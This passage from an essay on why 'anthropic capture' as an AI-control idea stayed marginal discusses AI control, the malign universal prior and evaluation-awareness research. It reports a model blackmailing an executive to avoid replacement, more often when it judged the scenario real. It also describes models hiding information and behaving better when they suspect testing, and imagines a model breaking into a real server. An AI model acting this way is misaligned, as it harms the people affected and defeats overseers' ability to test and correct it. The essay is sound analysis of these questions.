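The first would be fairly cheap to run but hard to interpret. It relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. Habdank spends much of the paper arguing that this method teaches models to look obedient without changing their goals. A model trained this way might learn to mention the optimizer whenever an examiner would like it to. He concedes that an AI could fake the belief, and that a superintelligent one might reject it in favour of a simpler explanation of the world.

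The second concession is more damaging. Nelson's rogue AI was supposed to hold back because the best available evidence suggested that it might really be a copy. But if Habdank's AI examined the evidence for its religion, it would find a preprint explaining that someone had invented the religion to control it.

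## Why the idea stayed marginal

By 2026 anthropic capture had a name, a box in a well-known book and some scattered forum posts and preprints, but it had no research programme. The reasons are hard to establish because people who decide not to work on an idea rarely publish that decision. Four explanations are plausible: researchers had other priorities, they distrusted beliefs about simulations, the main forum for such ideas discouraged discussion of a closely related subject, or nobody could test the idea.

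### A temporary and auxiliary measure

Bostrom opens chapter 12 of his book, three chapters after Box 8, by calling capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". Unless people plan to keep a superintelligence confined forever, he writes, they will have to master motivation selection. They can't wait until an AI understands human values, because by then it may resist changes to its goals, but a more primitive AI may be unable to represent any human value. Bostrom thought this problem deserved some of the next generation's best mathematical talent.

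He judges individual methods similarly in chapter 9. He calls physical boxing "icing on the cake". He considers tripwires important during development but doubts that they could constrain a full superintelligence. He considers a radically stunted AI safe, but some other system could still set off an intelligence explosion a little later. In chapter 12, capability control supports a plan he calls motivational scaffolding. Developers would start an AI with simple interim goals, hold back dangerous skills such as strategic planning, and install its permanent goals once it could represent them. The capability controls would only have to work until then.

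Other writers also doubted that confinement would work. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had called it "intrinsically impractical" in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He expected that within a few years the captive could offer "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey had found a consensus that external constraints would not hold a superintelligence. The post *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a solution but is not itself a solution. It adds that this view may be too pessimistic, since an AI under control might help people reach a more stable situation. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in Bostrom's book, includes the step "Value-based control methods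 required". Friendly AI researchers were working on motivation selection almost by definition.

Anthropic capture avoids the usual objection that a clever enough AI will get around its controls, but it is still fair to call it "temporary" and "auxiliary". It is temporary because it applies mainly to AIs that haven't yet expanded into space, and auxiliary because it restrains only AIs with modest goals, which someone would first have to install.

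Other auxiliary methods attracted plenty of work, however, so a low ranking doesn't explain the neglect of anthropic capture. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who had both written about stranger ways to influence an AI, proved that a broad class of agents can learn to be indifferent to whether anyone presses their off switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote in 2019 that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build a question-answering system with no internet access instead of a general-purpose agent. In September 2026 the governor of California signed an executive order to speed up two AI safety laws, which may lead to a kill switch.

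Bostrom suggests in an endnote that anyone who combines several safety mechanisms should work on each as if it had to be sufficient alone, because a leaky bucket inside another leaky bucket still leaks. By that standard, even a weak method like anthropic capture deserved a serious attempt to find out how likely it was to fail. *Superintelligence 13* invited readers to choose any control method and work out its details, but its two examples were a cryptographic box and an AI that heavily discounts the future.

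Anthropic capture stood apart because Bostrom, who named it, considered it esoteric. In his summary table of control methods, he calls it a "very important possibility" but warns in the same sentence that it involves esoteric considerations. He had already put the more ordinary problems first in the endnote to Box 8, implying that anthropic capture could wait. These remarks are the closest thing to a stated explanation from the time for why the idea stayed marginal.

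Anthropic capture may also have offered researchers less to work on than other control methods. An engineer can build a better box, and a mathematician can prove something about off switches. In Nelson's version, people could at least make a promise, but in Bostrom's there was nothing to build except an AI with a modest goal, which was already part of motivation selection. This part of the explanation is an inference, since nobody at the time gave it as a reason for working on something else.

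### Simulators nobody invited

Anthropic capture helps people only if the AI expects its simulators to reward good treatment of people. Nelson had listed competing simulation arguments among the ways his scheme could fail, and a member of the 2014 reading group had asked about "misanthropic capture". In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a much more specific reason to worry, which applied even to a system with no goals.

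His argument concerns the universal prior, the rule by which AIXI favours short explanations. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later exposition of the argument, calls it the Solomonoff prior and introduces it as a way to assign a probability to any finite string of symbols. Bostrom had mentioned the same prior in an endnote a couple of pages after Box 8, while explaining why it may be useless to deprive a superintelligence of data. The superintelligence might start from different possible laws of physics and work out which planets would form, what life and societies would develop on them, how those societies would try to control an AI, and how an AI could defeat their methods.

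Christiano argues that if a predictor considers every possible universe, some of those universes contain intelligent inhabitants who can in turn think about the predictor.

In his example, people in 2020 connect a camera to an AI, collect a sequence of bits from it and use the universal prior to predict the next ones. They then rely on the predictions for decisions with large economic consequences. The argument runs roughly as follows:

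1. One program that explains the bits contains the laws of our universe and instructions for finding the camera's data in it. It predicts honestly.
2. Other short programs describe quite different universes, and in some of these intelligent life evolves.
3. The inhabitants work out that people elsewhere may use the universal prior to make important decisions. They would like to influence those decisions.
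4. They simulate worlds like ours, look for predictors that matter, and copy the data those predictors receive. They write the copy in a place in their own universe where a short program would read it.
5. A program that runs their universe and reads from that place now fits everything the camera has recorded, so the predictor takes it seriously.
6. At a moment of their choosing, the inhabitants stop copying and write whatever will lead people to do what they want.

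Christiano thought such a roundabout explanation might be no longer than the honest one, because the camera's data is not a particularly natural sequence in terms of fundamental physics. The honest program has to pick out one device in an enormous universe. The inhabitants of the other universe can choose an output location that is easy to describe, and can find the camera by looking for decisions worth influencing.

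As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that both universes have equally short laws, and that the honest program needs 200 bits to locate the camera, while the rival program needs 30 bits to locate the place where its inhabitants write. The inhabitants also have to divide the weight they control among all the sequences they might want to imitate. If this camera gets a billionth of it, that is equivalent to another 30 bits. The rival program then needs 140 fewer bits than the honest one and gets about 10⁴² times the weight. If the camera's share were smaller than about one part in 10⁵¹, the honest program would get more weight.

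*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which this would matter a great deal. People feed a predictor the bits from a sensor and use it to predict the next ones, which a colleague in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. A good prediction gives them the results of that year of thought without the wait. But if the predictor gives most of its weight to a program with scheming inhabitants, people receive a message from those inhabitants and may believe that it came from their colleague.

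This differs from anthropic capture in Bostrom's sense because the predictor has no goal and nobody offers it a reward. In both cases, though, the system's output depends on who might be simulating its situation and what they want. For an agent like AIXI, which uses the same prior to choose its actions, the two problems merge, because the rivals could also set the rewards it expects to receive. Nelson's model allowed only two explanations of AIXI's observations, and Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect a third that might outweigh both.

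Nelson and Bostrom had treated the AI's doubt about its world as an opportunity, but the same doubt would give influence to any civilisation that cared to use it, and people could not choose which one did. Researchers who took this seriously had little reason to encourage an AI to think about simulators. The two expositions call the prior "malign" because of this risk, and the one with the sealed room goes through problems that make it malign and possible solutions. A complete solution would probably also remove the doubt that anthropic capture depends on.

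The main reply is that malign programs do not make up the bulk of the universal prior. One reason to agree is that if a short rule such as "find the predictor whose decisions matter most" is enough to locate the camera, an honest program can apply that rule directly to our universe, without including the other civilisation. Nelson's model used a rule of this sort to locate AIXI. A defender of Christiano's argument can answer that the inhabitants might use selection methods too complicated to fit into a short program, and that a short program can still include these methods by letting intelligent life evolve and work them out. Nobody can settle this by comparing the programs' lengths, since the programs are far too long to write down.

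Another reply is that no real system uses the universal prior. Christiano explicitly ignores how much computing the programs in his example need, and a program that runs an entire universe, in which a civilisation simulates ours, would need an enormous amount. A predictor that penalised slow programs might therefore give the rivals very little weight. The penalty could also ruin Nelson's scheme. In his coin puzzle, the program for "Alice won" has to calculate everything her friendly AI does, including its false observations for AIXI. If a program's weight halves whenever its running time doubles, and Alice's world takes a thousand times as long to calculate as Bob's, the penalty alone uses up the ten-bit margin and AIXI takes over.

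Rival simulators appear in the record as an objection to the idea from 2007 onwards, but it is an inference that this objection explains the idea's neglect. The writers who wanted to make the universal prior safe were not discussing whether to pursue anthropic capture. Christiano's argument came nine years after Nelson's message, so it cannot explain the silence before 2016.

### The post that LessWrong removed

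In July 2010 LessWrong removed a post about acausal threats and restricted discussion of the subject. In an acausal threat, as in an acausal trade, the parties cannot contact each other, but one tries to influence the other by being the sort of agent that would punish it. The threat in this case was that a future superintelligence might punish people who had foreseen it and failed to help create it, an idea that became widely known as Roko's basilisk.

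Nelson's promise is similar. It also relies on a punishment that makes sense only because somebody in another situation can predict it, although in this case people threaten the AI. Most of the public argument about Nelson's proposal after 2007 also took place on LessWrong. Users who saw a moderator remove one post about threats between simulated and real agents could reasonably have decided to avoid the subject.

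Users of the same forum don't seem to have been much deterred. Later that year, they debated Nelson's original message openly and at length, with examples that included torture inside a simulation. One participant called such threats a "peculiar insanity" and thought the ideas "somewhat dangerous", since some versions seemed to make people crazy, but still discussed them in several long comments. Another asked why the topic didn't come up more often. This could be a sign that the rule had frightened people off, but the person asking showed no awareness of any rule.

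The restriction also did not apply elsewhere. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book, which covers both anthropic capture and threats against simulated minds. Even on LessWrong, a post for the 2014 reading group put anthropic capture on the agenda, but most members preferred to discuss the other methods. And very few people had taken up Nelson's proposal in the three years before the restriction began, which the restriction cannot explain.

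We can't rule out that some people were discouraged from posting, because there would be no record of posts they decided not to write. But this explanation is also an inference, and the open debate a few months later counts against it.

### Ideal agents and trained models

The AIs in these arguments assign a definite probability to being in a simulation, and have a goal precise enough to classify as modest or insatiable. The systems that later dominated AI research learn their behaviour from huge amounts of data. Their developers don't specify a probability for the simulation hypothesis, and often can't tell whether a model has a final goal.

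A member of the 2014 reading group raised a similar difficulty about two other methods, stunting and tripwires. The commenter wrote that people could not judge how powerful these methods were until there were engineering specifications to examine. Their own plan was to run an AI a hundred times more slowly than a human brain in a specially designed game world. Developers should redesign the AI and start again if it became threatening there, but the absence of a threat would not by itself show that it was ready for the real world.

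Bostrom also doubted that behavioural tests were informative. Anthropic capture would make them even less so, since an AI that behaved well because it suspected it was in a simulation would pass them all. Developers would have to release the AI to find out whether that suspicion also restrained it in the real world.

Researchers can now at least study what models do when they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) placed models in an invented company where the models handled email and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or an evaluation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it concluded that it was being evaluated.

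The model sorted these runs itself, so the comparison doesn't prove that its conclusion caused the difference. Something else in its reasoning might have produced both. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a cause. It covers covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be undergoing an evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them.

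Neither experiment shows a model weighing up the preferences of somebody who might be running its world. The results resemble anthropic capture on a small scale, in that a system suspects its surroundings are artificial and behaves better. But suspecting a test is different from expecting a reward from simulators, because the supposed testers are ordinary people in the model's own world. A model may also behave well in test-like situations because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar ones, without calculating what anybody will do to it later.

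The blackmail experiment also shows how much anthropic capture would require of an AI. Every run was fictional, but when the model decided that the company was real, it blackmailed the executive more than half the time. Bostrom's AI would have to keep considering that it might be in a simulation, even when its surroundings seemed thoroughly convincing, and let that possibility affect its decision.

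Belief in a simulation could also loosen restraint. Developers might give a model a security exercise that involves breaking into practice computers. If the model mistakes a real company's server for one of them, it has less reason to stop, because the break-in appears harmless and appears to be what its examiners want. The example shows the practical importance of Bostrom's condition that the AI must expect a reward for cooperating and none for misbehaving, since many of the artificial worlds that people build for AI systems reward winning.

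For people who test models, a model's suspicion that it is being tested is mostly a nuisance. They want to know how a model will act when it believes the consequences are real, and they can't learn this from one that has recognised the test. People who worried about the universal prior had a different problem, but they similarly wanted systems whose behaviour doesn't depend on who they think is watching.

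Researchers may have set anthropic capture aside because it couldn't be tested, but this explanation is also inferred, since nobody seems to have given that reason. It accounts better for the past few years than for the earlier period. In 2007, and still in 2014, hardly any proposal for controlling a superintelligence could be tested, and several untestable ones attracted far more discussion than anthropic capture. Once experiments on trained models became possible, anthropic capture, which concerns what an ideal agent should believe, had to compete with questions that a researcher could answer in a few weeks.

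### How the explanations rank

Of the four explanations, the preference for other work has the strongest evidence, because only this one was stated at the time about anthropic capture in particular. It came from Bostrom, whose book introduced most readers to the idea. His general preference for motivation selection would have left anthropic capture with the same modest following as boxes and off switches. His advice to deal with mundane problems first explains why its following was even smaller.

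The second objection concerns rival simulators. Critics raised it repeatedly, Nelson accepted it, and researchers working on the universal prior treated an AI's beliefs about simulators as a fault to repair. There is no record of anyone abandoning anthropic capture for this reason, but it is the most damaging of the four objections because it gives people a reason to prefer that the idea not work at all.

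Untestability ranks third among the explanations. It fits the way the field changed, but that fit is the only evidence for it, and it explains little about the years before Bostrom's book. LessWrong's restriction ranks last because it began three years after Nelson's message and didn't prevent a long public argument about that message a few months later. It would rank higher only if people who had meant to write about AI deterrence reported that the rule had stopped them.
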